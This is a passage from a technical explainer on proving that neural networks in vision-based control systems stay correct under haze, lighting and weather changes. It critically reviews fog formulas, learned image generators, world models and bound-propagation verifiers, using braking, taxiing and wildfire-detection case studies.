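| 3 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.764 | 0.713 | 105 m | 120 m |
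| 15 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.760 | 0.810 | 105 m | 90 m |

The opposite rankings described earlier come from image 4, and image 52 shows the same pattern. The paper's text reverses the rankings for image 52, but its figures contradict this. On the other four images, the networks tie on the pixel measure. That measure takes only three evenly spaced values, which are probably steps of the search, so tied networks may still differ slightly.

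For a sign at 50 metres, the visibility range of 100 to 2,000 metres in the earlier box example corresponds to ε from about 0.07 to 0.78. Only two of the twelve haze thresholds are above 0.78, so in the other ten cases the network fails somewhere inside the box.

These distances depend on several assumptions. Paterson and colleagues treat ε only as a proxy for density, and a given ε determines only the ratio of V to d. If the sign is 25 metres away, the figures for image 114 halve to about 125 and 295 metres. The distances are also correct only if the photograph contains no haze of its own. If visibility was 2,000 metres when it was taken, 1A fails when visibility drops to about 220 metres, not 250. Koschmieder's own threshold for visibility was 2% contrast, which would change 250 metres to about 325. Cameras usually store brightness on a nonlinear scale, so mixing stored values only approximates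 mixing light.

Even the measured visibility may differ slightly from the visibility through a camera. According to the Met Office's *How we measure visibility*, the sensors at British weather stations measure how a beam weakens, which is usually close to, but not the same as, the visibility of a distant object against its background.

### Where uniform haze goes wrong

A uniform fog density suits a speed sign because the whole sign is at nearly the same distance. In a road scene with a visibility of 250 metres, the correct density is 0.30 for an obstacle at 30 metres and 0.91 for trees at 200 metres. Using 0.30 everywhere leaves the trees much too clear, and using 0.91 almost erases the obstacle.

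The remedy is to give each pixel its own distance dᵢ and its own density, 1 − exp(−βdᵢ). As the fog thickens, the pixels then change at different rates, and the image follows a curve instead of a straight line. An engineer can divide the range of β into short pieces and replace the curve in each piece with a straight line plus a small allowance for error. For visibility between 100 and 2,000 metres, 57 equal pieces keep this error below 0.001, half the smallest pixel change in the table above, for everything within 200 metres. Finding the distance for every pixel is harder, because an ordinary photograph doesn't record it.

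Other conditions cannot be simulated from distance alone. Koschmieder's law assumes uniform light along the path, so it does not describe fog at night, when headlights illuminate the nearest droplets most strongly. A wet road reflects lamps and sky that may lie outside the photograph. A drop on the lens distorts only part of the image, but the blur formula applies equally to every part. Paterson and colleagues leave such drops to future work. WMO advises more care with optical range in rain and snow than in fog.

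Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, compared Koschmieder fog with the fog in CARLA, a driving simulator. In the road area of the image, the formula reproduced the simulated fog fairly well, with an R² of 0.848, where 1 would be a perfect match. But their steering network reacted far more strongly to the formula's fog, so they abandoned the formula. A network may therefore respond differently to images that match closely. Here the formula exaggerated the fog's effect on the network, which would lead to false alarms. A formula that understated the effect could produce a proof of safety for a car that is unsafe in the simulator.

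They replaced the haze colour C with a second image F of the same scene, which the simulator rendered from the same camera position in fog, at night or in low sun:

x′ = (1 − ε) · x + ε · F

Each pixel is still linear in ε, so verification is no harder than before, and at ε = 1 the image has the correct depth and lighting. At night, for example, the simulated headlights brighten about a quarter of the pixels and the rest darken, which no single value of b can reproduce. The method needs a pair of images that differ only in the condition. Ghalan and colleagues considered a dataset of real photographs, but its clear and adverse views came from separate drives, so the viewpoint and the scene also differed. They also left out rain because the simulator varies it randomly over time, so no single image F can represent it.

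The images between the two ends are less realistic. Halfway between a clear day and a night with headlights, the image looks like a double exposure rather than dusk. These images still matter because the largest error can occur there. Ghalan and colleagues measured the average change in steering along a route, as a multiple of the change that would take the car out of its lane. On one of their two roads, for a network trained only in clear conditions, this ratio was 0.69 in full fog but 1.01 at ε = 0.41. In low sun it was 0.37 at full strength and 1.87 at ε = 0.60. Checking only the two end images would have passed this network in both conditions.

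The network steered the car out of its lane on every simulated lap in fog and in low sun, which Ghalan and colleagues attribute to the intermediate strengths of these conditions. That explanation is doubtful because the laps used the full-strength conditions, where the computed change in steering was within the limit. Their measure may have missed another cause, such as the change in the camera's view once the car begins to drift.

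### Brightness and contrast on the runway

*Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing* applied the brightness and contrast formulas to a prototype network from industry with about 8,000 ReLUs. The network sorts pictures taken from taxiing aircraft into aircraft, vehicles, people and scenes without an object. The researchers cut these pictures from video that Airbus had collected on 400 flights, and each was reduced to 32 by 32 grey pixels. The network classified 1,145 of 1,342 test pictures correctly. For each of these 1,145, the researchers used Marabou to check whether the answer stayed the same under every change up to a given size, allowing a little over six hours per run.

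| Permitted change | Pictures with a proof | Average time per proof |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness, b up to ±0.1 | 1,073 of 1,097 (98%) | 80 s |
| Brightness, b up to ±0.5 | 958 of 1,097 (87%) | 84 s |
| Contrast, c from 0.9 to 1.1 | 1,103 of 1,145 (96%) | 19 s |
| Contrast, c from 0.5 to 1.5 | 839 of 1,145 (73%) | 29 s |
| Noise up to ±0.05 in each pixel | 235 of 1,097 (21%) | 315 s |
| Noise up to ±0.1 in each pixel | 14 of 1,097 (1%) | 1,887 s |
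| Noise up to ±0.05 and b up to ±0.5 | 52 of 1,097 (5%) | 760 s |

The rows for brightness and noise exclude 48 pictures whose analysis took more than 80 hours. With noise of 0.05, Marabou found counterexamples for 325 pictures and left 537 undecided.

The combined row is possible because brightness remains linear when the photograph varies. The sets are nested, so the researchers could also infer about 60% of the results from other runs.

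The brightness result is impressive, but the published formula does not cap values at 1. With b = 0.5, pixels of 0.6 and 0.8 become 1.1 and 1.3, which preserves the difference between them. In a real overexposed picture, both would be 1, and an edge between them would disappear. The proofs do not cover this loss of detail, which is one of the main ways strong light harms an image. The researchers also note that Airbus will not use this version of the network in its products.

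### Sensor blur in a wildfire detector

The proofs about brightness, contrast or haze alone each had one unknown. In *veriFIRE*, Refaeli, Swisa and colleagues (2026) attempted proofs with four unknowns at once. They studied an airborne system that Elbit Systems developed to detect wildfires in infrared images. From far away, a new fire is smaller than a pixel, and the sensor's optics spread its light over five by five pixels. The exact spread differs slightly between sensors because of manufacturing tolerances.

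The sensor's manufacturer supplies a function that gives the 25 pixel values for a fire at a given position within the central pixel and a given blur width σ. The function is too complicated for current verifiers, so Refaeli and colleagues trained a small network to imitate it. They connected this network to the detector by placing the artificial fire in a recorded background image. The combined network has four inputs: two for position, one for σ and one for the fire's intensity. The claim is that the detector's score stays above the alarm threshold for every combination of inputs in a given box.

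Each background had a time limit of four hours. Of the 2,011 runs, 548 (27%) produced a proof, 212 (11%) produced a counterexample and 1,251 (62%) reached the time limit. (The paper's description of the experiment mentions only 1,698 backgrounds.) A counterexample took 44 seconds on average and a proof more than two hours. The published average over all runs, 2,188 seconds, counts the unfinished runs as zero. Counting them as four hours each gives an average of about three hours.

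For comparison, they checked a claim with a single unknown, that the detector's score never falls below its starting value as the same fire grows up to twice as intense. All 2,011 runs finished within five minutes and produced 1,134 proofs and 877 counterexamples. Both checks used the same detector, so the extra inputs and the imitation network probably explain most of the difference in difficulty.

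The proofs about blur apply only to the network that imitates the manufacturer's function. On test data, the two differed by less than the sensor's own noise, and Refaeli and colleagues consider this difference negligible. But they measured it only on samples, and a network can react to very small changes, as the speed-sign networks did to a pixel change of 0.002. A score just above the alarm threshold could therefore fall below it. Refaeli and colleagues plan to verify the imitation network in future work.

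### Proofs about individual photographs

Each of these proofs starts from one image and covers only the changes that the formula can make to it. A proof for one photograph of a speed sign covers a range of haze densities, but not the same sign from a metre closer or with the sun on the other side. Proofs for a large collection of photographs would still leave views between them uncovered. If an object moves by one pixel, pixels along its edge may change from dark to bright, which is far more than the noise of 0.05 that the runway network provably tolerated on only 21% of its pictures.

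The share of photographs with a proof also helps estimate how the network will perform on new ones, though it doesn't guarantee the result for any single new photograph. If the 1,097 runway photographs are a fair sample, the network probably withstands the same changes in brightness on about 87% of similar photographs that it labels correctly.

The guarantee for the braking car covers ranges of distances and speeds. The formulas can add haze to a photograph taken 30 metres from the obstacle, but they cannot turn it into the view from 29.4 metres. To produce that view, g has to generate the image from the state itself. Researchers trained a network to do this for the braking task.

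## Turning conditions into images with learned models

Haze has a simple formula because it changes every pixel by the same rule. A formula for snow would need the shape, slope and temperature of every surface in view. Snow settles on the road and on the roof of a parked car but not on the car's doors, it melts first where tyres have passed, and it hides lane markings that are visible in the original photograph.

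A low sun causes similar trouble. On flat ground, an obstacle 1.5 metres tall casts a shadow 1.5/tan(e) metres long when the sun is at elevation e. The shadow is 8.5 metres long at 10 degrees and 17 metres at 5. A patch of road in the direction of the shadow, 12 metres from the obstacle, is therefore bright at 10 degrees and dark at 5, while patches on either side hardly change. Which pixels darken depends on the shape of the obstacle and on trees and buildings that may be outside the picture.

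Researchers have instead trained networks on example images to imitate changes in lighting and weather. Some of these networks alter a photograph, as the formulas do, while others generate the whole image from the state.

### Learning a set of images from pairs

Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, start from pairs of images that show the same scene before and after a change. Their lighting data contains about a thousand scenes, each under 25 different lightings. From these pairs they train a network g that takes a photograph x and a list of numbers z, and returns an altered photograph. The numbers in z are latents, which means inputs that control whatever variation the other input leaves open. The learned set for a photograph x is

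{ g(x, z) : ‖z‖ ≤ r }

or in words, every image that g produces from x when z stays within a distance r of the centre. Nobody decides beforehand what each latent should do. Training settles that.

The model is trained as a conditional variational autoencoder. During training, an encoder network takes both images of a pair and outputs a narrow probability distribution over latent values. The decoder, g, then rebuilds the changed image from the original and a latent sampled from that distribution. The training loss penalises both the error in the rebuilt image and the difference between the encoder's distribution and one predicted by a third network, which sees only the original. The encoder is not needed after training.

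For a safety proof, the learned set has to contain the images that really occur. Wong and Kolter call an approximate version of this the necessary subset property, which requires the set to have a member within a small distance of a real changed image. They prove that good training leads to this property. Suppose the rebuilt image has an average squared error D when z follows some bell-shaped distribution, and a ball holds 90% of that distribution. Some z in the ball must give an error of at most D/0.9, because otherwise the average would exceed D. The encoder's distribution depends on the changed image, while the centre of the learned set depends only on the original. The second penalty limits the distance between the two, so a somewhat larger ball is enough.

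The theorem applies to pairs on which the training loss is small, so it gives no assurance about kinds of lighting absent from the data. Even a nearby member of the set differs from the real image. For the lighting model, the average distance on test scenes was 0.006. If that is a mean squared error on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, a typical pixel is off by about 0.08, 40 times the change that fooled one of the speed-sign networks. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the danger, because the change that fooled the network was a worst case, with every pixel free to move in the most harmful direction. Still, a network may be right on the set's closest member and wrong on the real image.

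Wong and Kolter used the set mainly for training. They trained networks to label the materials in a scene, then searched for the most harmful lighting within a radius of 17. Under that lighting, a network trained against such searches had an accuracy of 35.4%, compared with 27.1% for one trained only on the recorded lightings. Under ordinary changes of lighting, the second network did better, with 45.2% to the first's 41.7%. Because the worst-case figures come from a search, accuracy in the true worst case may be lower. Wong and Kolter also computed certificates with randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to the input many times, takes a vote on the results, and gives probabilistic guarantees.

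### Joining the generator to the network

Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, replaced the search with a proof. As with the haze layer, they put the generator in front of the classifier f to make a single network:

z → g(x, z) → f(g(x, z))

The verifier then checks whether the label stays correct for every z with ‖z‖ ≤ δ. Bounding the two networks together is more precise than computing a range for each pixel and passing those ranges to the classifier. Separate ranges would let the pixels vary independently, which would recreate the ball of pixel changes that the learned set was supposed to replace.

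One technical obstacle was the sigmoid, 1/(1 + exp(−v)), which generators usually apply last to turn any number v into a brightness between 0 and 1. The sigmoid is curved, but verifiers such as Marabou work with functions made of straight pieces. A 32 by 32 colour image needs 3,072 sigmoids, one for each of the three colour values in every pixel.

The standard remedy is to enclose the curve between straight lines. Suppose v lies between −2 and 2 for one pixel, so its brightness lies between 0.12 and 0.88. Two parallel lines with a slope of 0.105 enclose the curve over this range. At v = 0, they allow any brightness from 0.33 to 0.67, although the sigmoid gives exactly 0.5. The verifier may then report a misclassified image in which this pixel has v = 0 and brightness 0.6. The generator cannot produce that image, so the counterexample is false.

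Wu and colleagues use each false counterexample to improve the enclosure where it failed. In this example, they would add an upper bound with a kink at v = 0. The bound follows a straight line from 0.12 at v = −2 to 0.5 at v = 0, then rises with a slope of 0.25, the sigmoid's slope at v = 0. The sigmoid never rises above this bound, so the method remains sound, and the bound rules out a brightness of 0.6 at v = 0. The verifier must treat the two sides of the kink as separate cases, which takes time. The program therefore adds at most 30 such bounds in the first round and doubles the limit in each later round.

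This refinement modestly increased the largest radius the verifier could certify, by 5% to 13%, on slanted handwritten digits and small photographs with fog. It required a moderate amount of extra computation.

They then checked the first 100 CIFAR-10 pictures that the classifier labelled correctly, with a limit of 20 minutes each. These are the numbers of pictures with a proof:

| Change | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.5 |
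|---|---|---|---|
| Blur | 100 | 99 | 94 |
| Brightness | 97 | 96 | 86 |
| Contrast | 97 | 95 | 77 |
| Fog | 84 | 64 | 11 |

The published table does not distinguish pictures with a counterexample from those on which the verifier timed out, so the figure of 11 for fog may be due to the classifier, the verifier or both.

In this generator, z = 1 is one standard deviation from the centre. If a single latent controls the fog, a radius of 0.5 covers 38% of the variation in the model's distribution, and a smaller share if there are more latents. Even the widest proofs in the table therefore leave out most of the fog in that distribution. The same radius also covers a different range of fog for each photograph, because the standard deviation depends on the photograph.

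Wu and colleagues used a program to add fog, blur and the other changes to clear pictures. Their experiments did not include snow, although the paper opens with the example of snow on a street sign and its title refers to real-world shifts. The experiments show that the method works on a learned generator, but not yet that it works on one trained on real bad weather. Wu and colleagues note that collecting such data may be expensive, since someone has to photograph the same street at different times of day.

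They also suggest examining failures. Each counterexample comes with its z, so an engineer can generate the picture and look at it. The classifier is at fault if the picture shows a plausible foggy truck that it calls a car, but if the picture is a grey smear, the generator needs more training. They want people to inspect the generator's images as a regular part of verification.

### Generating the view from the state

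All these sets still start from a photograph, so they cannot supply the views between recorded states that a proof about the closed loop needs.

Serrano, Sylla and Warren (2020), in *Generate and Verify Semantically Meaningful Formal Analysis of Neural Network Perception Systems*, trained a decoder on 10,000 images from a driving simulator. Given a car's distance from a lane marking and its angle to the marking, the decoder draws the view from the car as a black-and-white image of 16 by 16 pixels. They joined this decoder to a network that estimates the distance, divided the range of distances and angles into 400 cells, and tried to prove that the estimate is within 0.25 metres of the truth everywhere in each cell. A counterexample is a distance and an angle, which an engineer can interpret without looking at a picture.

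In another experiment, the lane marking had a gap of varying width. Serrano and colleagues used a noise latent to represent the width instead of adding it as an input. The width stood in for variation that engineers cannot or do not want to define.

Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, applied the idea to closed-loop control. Their example is an aircraft that has to stay on the runway while taxiing. Its state is its sideways distance from the centreline and its heading error. They trained a conditional generative adversarial network (GAN). A GAN trains a generator network against a second network that tries to tell generated images from real ones. Theirs is conditional because the generator also receives the aircraft's state. Two noise latents, each between −0.8 and 0.8, account for differences between pictures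 taken in the same state.

Joining this generator to the perception network reduces the problem's inputs from the 128 pixels of the aircraft's image to four. But the researchers had to shrink colour images of 200 by 360 pixels to grey ones of 8 by 16. They also replaced the trained generator with a smaller network that imitates it, because the original was too hard to verify. The proof therefore applies to this smaller network, which approximates the original generator's imitation of a flight simulator.

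Cai and colleagues extended the approach to the braking car. Their generator for greyscale images takes the distance to the obstacle and four noise latents, each between −0.01 and 0.01, and the verifier lets the latents change at every step. Their generator for colour images has 3.86 million parameters, compared with 430,000 for the greyscale one.

### What an interval of noise means

A completed proof over the grey generator would show that the car is safe for every latent between −0.01 and 0.01. An engineer could not tell from these bounds whether the proof covers dusk, because training did not tie particular latents to particular lighting conditions. One latent may control both brightness and the colour of the road, or may do almost nothing. Even the width of the range is hard to judge, because it may be a small part of the range used in training or all of it.

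The central difficulty with learned image models is that nothing connects Z to the physical conditions in Ξ when the latent is noise, whereas Koschmieder's law does so for haze. Sets learned from pairs have the same difficulty.

To check a single photograph, such as one taken at dusk, a program can search for the latents that best reproduce it and test whether they lie inside Z. Wong and Kolter measure their necessary subset property this way. But even if a hundred dusk photographs pass, this does not establish that all dusk photographs would, and it does not give a limit on the sun's height that a car could use to determine when the guarantee no longer applies.

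Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* that because the generator's latents have no physical meaning, engineers must choose wide bounds to be safe. The generator then produces images that no camera would take, and the verifier has to account for all of them, which can cause false alarms. In their braking test, a GAN's noise also changed parts of the background irrelevant to the controller. Narrow bounds avoid these false alarms, but they may make the proof easier by leaving out real images.

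### A latent with a physical unit

In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande and colleagues use physical quantities as the latents, so the meaning of each latent is fixed in advance. A world model is a network that learns to generate what a system would observe in its environment. They call theirs stochastic because it can produce many images for one state. It has no noise input, so the state and the latents fully determine the image.

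The network's inputs get their meaning from the training data. Each training image comes with the state and the sun's height at which the simulator rendered it, and the network has to reproduce the image from those numbers. An input of 20 degrees therefore has to produce the image with the sun at 20 degrees. A GAN's generator only has to produce plausible images, so its latents need not correspond to any particular physical quantity.

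The model for colour images of the braking task works as follows:

1. A layer of weighted sums turns the state, which is the distance and the speed, into 32 small grids of 4 by 4 numbers. Engineers call such grids feature maps, or channels.
2. Three stages enlarge the grids to 8 by 8, 16 by 16 and finally 32 by 32, while the number of channels falls to 8. Each stage applies a transposed convolution, which spreads each number over a small neighbourhood using learned weights, and then a rescaling called batch normalisation and a ReLU.
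3. The sun's height rescales and shifts the 8 channels.
4. A final convolution combines them into a red, a green and a blue channel.
5. The sun's height rescales and shifts these three channels as well, and the function tanh, an S-shaped curve like the sigmoid, brings the result into the range from −1 to 1.

The operation in steps 3 and 5 is feature-wise linear modulation, or FiLM. For a channel h and latents z it is

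FiLM(h; z) = (1 + γ(z)) · h + β(z)

where γ and β are weighted sums of the latents plus a constant, with separate weights for each channel. If γ is −0.5 and β is 0.1 at some sun height, a feature of 0.8 becomes 0.5 · 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.5. Applied to the colour channels, this is the contrast and brightness formula from before, with learned amounts for red, green and blue.

All FiLM weights are zero at the start of training, so the model is initially a decoder whose output does not depend on the sun, and it then learns how lighting changes that output. Because the modulation is the same at every position in a channel, the scene's geometry depends mainly on the state and its appearance mainly on the latents.

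That division makes the model small, but it also limits what the sun can do. Before the modulation, the channels depend only on the state. The first modulation makes each feature a linear function of the sun's height, and the second multiplies this by another linear function. For a given state, every pixel therefore has the form

tanh(a + b · z + c · z²)

with its own a, b and c, where z is the sun's height. A parabola changes direction at most once, and tanh preserves that. As the sun rises from the horizon to overhead, a pixel in this model can go from dark to bright and back, but not from dark to bright to dark to bright. On a real road, the shadows of a row of posts could cross the same spot one after another. The whole effect of the sun rests on 44 of the model's 28,591 parameters. In images of 32 by 32 pixels, moving shadows may not matter much, and a comparison with simulated camera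 images is a better test than counting parameters. But a world model of this design is better suited to changes in overall light than to changes that move across the scene.

### Why verifiers can bound it

Transposed convolutions and the other weighted sums are linear, so verifiers handle them exactly. Batch normalisation is also linear after training, because it then uses fixed constants. Some other common forms of normalisation divide by the spread of the layer's current values. Verifiers bound this division poorly, so Akinwande and colleagues avoided those forms. ReLU and tanh are nonlinear, but standard tools can already bound them between lines.

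That leaves the FiLM product. When both the state and the sun's height vary, it multiplies two unknowns, the same problem that arises when haze acts on an uncertain photograph. Akinwande and colleagues use a standard enclosure named after McCormick. Write a for the factor 1 + γ(z), and suppose a lies between a₁ and a₂ and h between h₁ and h₂. Then a − a₁ and h − h₁ are never negative, so neither is their product. Multiplying out gives

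a · h ≥ a₁ · h + h₁ · a − a₁ · h₁

in which the right-hand side has no product of unknowns. The other three pairs of limits give one more lower bound and two upper bounds in the same way.

If a lies between 0.5 and 1.5 and h between 0 and 2, then at a = 1 and h = 1 the bounds allow any product from 0.5 to 1.5, although the true value is 1. The largest error is a quarter of the product of the two ranges' widths, so halving the range of h halves the largest error. This is one reason to divide the starting states into small cells, in this case 0.6 metres by 0.3 metres per second. For a single exact state, the range of h has zero width and the bounds are exact.

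The world model's smaller size also helps. The GAN for the same colour images has about 130 times as many parameters. Akinwande and colleagues could decide most cells with the world model, but when they tried to verify the system with the GAN, the computation did not fit in the memory of a large graphics processor.

### What the sun model covers

The colour model's only latent is the sun's height, from 0 to 90 degrees, although the paper describes Ξ as lighting and weather. The training images come from one town, Town01, in the CARLA simulator. A program drove the car towards the obstacle 240 times, starting 5 to 60 metres away at 2 to 30 metres per second. It sampled a new sun height for each run and recorded 20 images per second, for a total of 13,056. Of the 240 runs, 150 were used for training, 40 for validation and 50 for testing, so the model learned the effect of the sun from 150 heights,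 or about one for every 0.6 degrees.

Training minimised the average difference between generated and recorded pixels, plus a term for structural similarity, which compares local patterns of brightness and contrast. It took about half a minute. Training did not depend on the controller or the verifier, so the same model could be used with a different controller.

A proof over this set does not cover fog, rain, cloud, or changes in the sun's direction relative to the car. The range stops at the horizon, so it leaves out civil twilight and night. The road and the obstacle are always the same. The perception network for colour images was trained on the same runs as the world model, so neither had training data from another street.

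The range is also wider than necessary. In London the sun never rises above about 62 degrees, so nearly a third of the range never occurs there. As with other impossible conditions, including these angles does no harm unless the car fails at them.

Akinwande and colleagues decided every cell on the grey version of the benchmark, but that version uses the older GAN from Cai and colleagues with its four noise latents. This result therefore does not cover any stated range of lighting. The other world models in the paper may also lack physical latents, because the paper gives one only for the colour braking model and refers to models without one when describing the tests. For the taxiing aircraft, the paper's example of what Ξ contains is position along the runway, which is neither lighting nor weather.

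Even so, the colour model, unlike a noise latent, has a range that an engineer can read and compare with an operational design domain. The engineer can also compute on the road whether the sun is inside that range. A second condition, such as fog density, would add only 22 parameters to the modulation, but the extra data would be a larger burden. If ten levels of each condition are enough, one condition needs ten simulator settings and three need a thousand.

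Each condition also needs a label. A simulator gives the exact value of every setting. For real photographs, the time and place give the sun's height, and an instrument can measure visibility. It is much less clear which numbers would describe a half-melted layer of snow with tyre tracks. Combining named inputs with a noise latent, as Serrano and colleagues do, may be the practical choice there, but the guarantee then has the noise latent's problem for the variation that the latent controls.

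### Models with one image per state

Geng and colleagues remove the latents. Their deterministic world model takes the state and returns a single 96-by-96-pixel greyscale image. Since the verifier has no latents to bound, its results are much tighter. On four control tasks, using a GAN made the bounds on how well the system met its requirement between 1.9 and 69 times as wide as with the deterministic model, and 3.8 times as wide for the braking car.

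They also train the model to preserve the parts of the image that affect the controller. A program covers small patches of each image in turn and records how much the controller's action changes. Pixels that affect the action more then count more in the training loss. A further term penalises any difference between the controller's actions on the generated and real images. This term also rewards the model for reproducing the controller's mistakes, so it does not simply favour a finding of safety. If the controller brakes too late on the real image, it should also brake too late on the generated one. The drawback is that the model is tied to one controller. Geng and colleagues found that when this term has a very large weight, the model learns to match the controller's actions rather than the camera's images.

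This approach doesn't help with a guarantee over lighting. Geng and colleagues define the camera with the state as its only input, so the claim has no "for every ξ" to prove. That is reasonable on their benchmarks. If the scene looks the same whenever the state is the same, a GAN's latents add variation that does not exist, and most of the extra width is unnecessary. But on a road where the light changes, some of that width represents variation the proof should cover. If the training images include both noon and dusk, a model that can produce only one image per state is drawn towards their average. A pixel of 0.8 at noon and 0.2 at dusk becomes about 0.5, which is correct at neither time. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that their model may struggle with large variations in lighting.

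An engineer could train one deterministic model for each of several lighting conditions and run a separate proof with each model. These proofs cover the chosen conditions but not those in between, and they assume that the light does not change during a run.

### Bounds on a reconstructed scene

A different way to obtain g is to reconstruct the scene in three dimensions and compute the image from the reconstruction. In Gaussian splatting, a program turns a set of photographs into a large number of soft, partly transparent blobs, each with a position, a shape, a colour and an opacity. To render a view, it projects the blobs onto the image and blends them from front to back. If blob i has brightness cᵢ and covers a pixel with opacity oᵢ, the pixel is

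x = c₁ · o₁ + c₂ · o₂ · (1 − o₁) + c₃ · o₃ · (1 − o₁) · (1 − o₂) + …

Abstract rendering does this computation for a whole range of camera positions and directions at once, and gives a lower and an upper bound for every pixel. Suppose a blob of brightness 0.2 is in front of an opaque one of brightness 0.9, and the front blob's opacity o₁ at a certain pixel varies between 0.3 and 0.6 as the camera moves. The pixel's brightness is then 0.9 − 0.7 · o₁, which lies between 0.48 and 0.69. With many blobs the bounds are harder to compute, partly because their front-to-back order can change with the camera's position.

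Splatting has an advantage over a trained decoder because its geometry comes from a reconstruction of a particular place and its rendering formula is known. For the braking car, a range of distances is a range of camera positions. But in splatting's basic form, the blobs keep the lighting of the original photographs, so a scene recorded at noon looks like noon from every angle. The bounds therefore cover changes in camera position but not changes in lighting or weather.

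To include lighting, the colours would have to vary. If each blob's colour varied independently within an interval, the result would be easy to bound, but the set would include, as the pixel ball does, scenes in which neighbouring patches of road brighten and darken at random. Making every colour a function of the sun's height would keep them consistent. Each term of the sum would then multiply a colour that depends on the sun by opacities that depend on the camera's position, so a verifier would again have to bound products of unknowns, now for every blob that contributes to a pixel.

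## Proving safety for every point in the set

When an image model replaces the camera, each cycle of the braking loop is a chain of network layers followed by two equations of motion. There are infinitely many sun heights from 0 to 90 degrees, so a program can't test them one by one. To prove that the car is safe at all of them, it has to pass the whole range through the chain at once. A network with a single input shows how this works and why a simple attempt can fail.

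### Intervals

Let b be a brightness factor between 0.6 and 1.2, and suppose a small network computes

y = ReLU(2b − 1) − ReLU(2b − 1.4)

where a positive y means "brake". The claim is that y is positive for every b in the range.

Interval arithmetic computes a lower and upper bound for each quantity, starting from the input. Here 2b − 1 lies between 0.2 and 1.4, and 2b − 1.4 lies between −0.2 and 1. ReLU turns negative values into 0, so the first term of y is between 0.2 and 1.4 and the second is between 0 and 1. The lower bound on their difference is 0.2 − 1 = −0.8, which doesn't prove the claim.

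The claim is true, however. Up to b = 0.7 the second term is 0 and y rises from 0.2 to 0.4. Above 0.7 both terms grow equally fast and y stays at 0.4. y could reach −0.8 only if b were 0.6 in the first term and 1.2 in the second. Interval arithmetic is sound, but it treats the two terms as independent even though both depend on the same b.

Cutting the range into four equal pieces limits how far apart the two values of b can be:

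| b | First term | Second term | Lower bound on y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 to 0.75 | 0.2 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.75 to 0.90 | 0.5 to 0.8 | 0.1 to 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.90 to 1.05 | 0.8 to 1.1 | 0.4 to 0.7 | 0.1 |
| 1.05 to 1.20 | 1.1 to 1.4 | 0.7 to 1.0 | 0.1 |

The bound is positive on every piece, so the claim holds for the whole range. Two pieces would not have been enough, since each gives a lower bound of −0.2.

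This remedy requires much more computation when there are several conditions. If each of k conditions needs four pieces, the program has to check 4^k combinations, which is 16 for two conditions, 1,024 for five and about a million for ten. Larger networks often need finer cuts too, because each layer can add to the error. For a small example network in *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (2025), interval arithmetic gives an output range of −56 to 32, while the true range is about −33 to 19.

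### Linear bounds

A better method writes the bounds in terms of b. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018) presented a general version called CROWN. CROWN encloses each nonlinear step between two straight lines, then combines the lines to bound the output between two linear functions of the input.

In the example, 2b − 1 is never negative, so the first ReLU changes nothing and the first term is exactly 2b − 1. The input to the second ReLU, v = 2b − 1.4, runs from −0.2 to 1. A straight line that joins the two ends of the ReLU curve over this range lies above the curve everywhere in between. Its formula is (v + 0.2)/1.2, or 5b/3 − 1 in terms of b. Therefore

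y ≥ (2b − 1) − (5b/3 − 1) = b/3

and since b is at least 0.6, y is at least 0.2. A single pass proves the claim without any cutting, and the bound happens to equal the true minimum.

Any line αv with α between 0 and 1 is a valid lower bound on the ReLU, and the choice of α affects the upper bound on y. With α = 0 the bound is 1.4, and with α = 1 it is 0.4, the true maximum. The best α depends on the network, so modern verifiers tune the slopes with the same kind of gradient method that trains networks. Poor tuning can prevent a proof from succeeding, but any proof that succeeds is still correct because every slope in this range gives a valid bound.

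α,β-CROWN, a verifier built on tuned linear bounds, ranked first of eight programs in *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024). Cai and colleagues used the verifier for the braking car, and Akinwande and colleagues started from the same techniques.

### The product of light and scene

For the product a · h in the colour world model, where a depends on the sun and h on the state, McCormick's enclosure gives two linear lower bounds. With the same ranges as before, 0.5 to 1.5 for a and 0 to 2 for h, they are

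a · h ≥ 0.5h

a · h ≥ 1.5h + 2a − 3

A verifier has to pass one linear bound to the layers that follow, and using either of these two alone can make the result looser than necessary. Suppose those layers compute a · h − a − h, whose true minimum is −1.5. Either bound alone gives only −2.5. The average of the two, h + a − 1.5, is also a valid lower bound, and subtracting a and h from it leaves exactly −1.5.

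According to *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), any such weighted average is valid. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (2024) treats the weight as another number to tune, because the bound that fits a product most closely may not give the best bound on the network's final output.

### Where to split

When tuned bounds are still too loose, the verifier splits the problem and bounds each part separately, a procedure called branch and bound. It stops when it has proved every part or found a counterexample in one.

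A verifier can split an input range, as in the table above, or it can split on a neuron. In the example, the second ReLU switches on at b = 0.7. Below that point y equals 2b − 1, and above it y equals 0.4, so one split at 0.7 makes the bounds exact. But a network with n undecided ReLUs can have up to 2ⁿ combinations of on and off, so the verifier has to choose the neurons whose splits are likely to tighten the bound most.

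Splitting input ranges is practical only when there are few inputs. A large part of the benefit of an image model is that it allows splitting a few physical quantities instead of every pixel value. Halving the range of every value in a 32 by 32 colour image would give 2^3072 parts, whereas halving the ranges of distance, speed and sun height gives eight.

### Why errors grow over a run

A safety proof for the car has to cover up to 238 iterations of the loop. If the program bounds one step at a time, each step starts from a set that is already too large.

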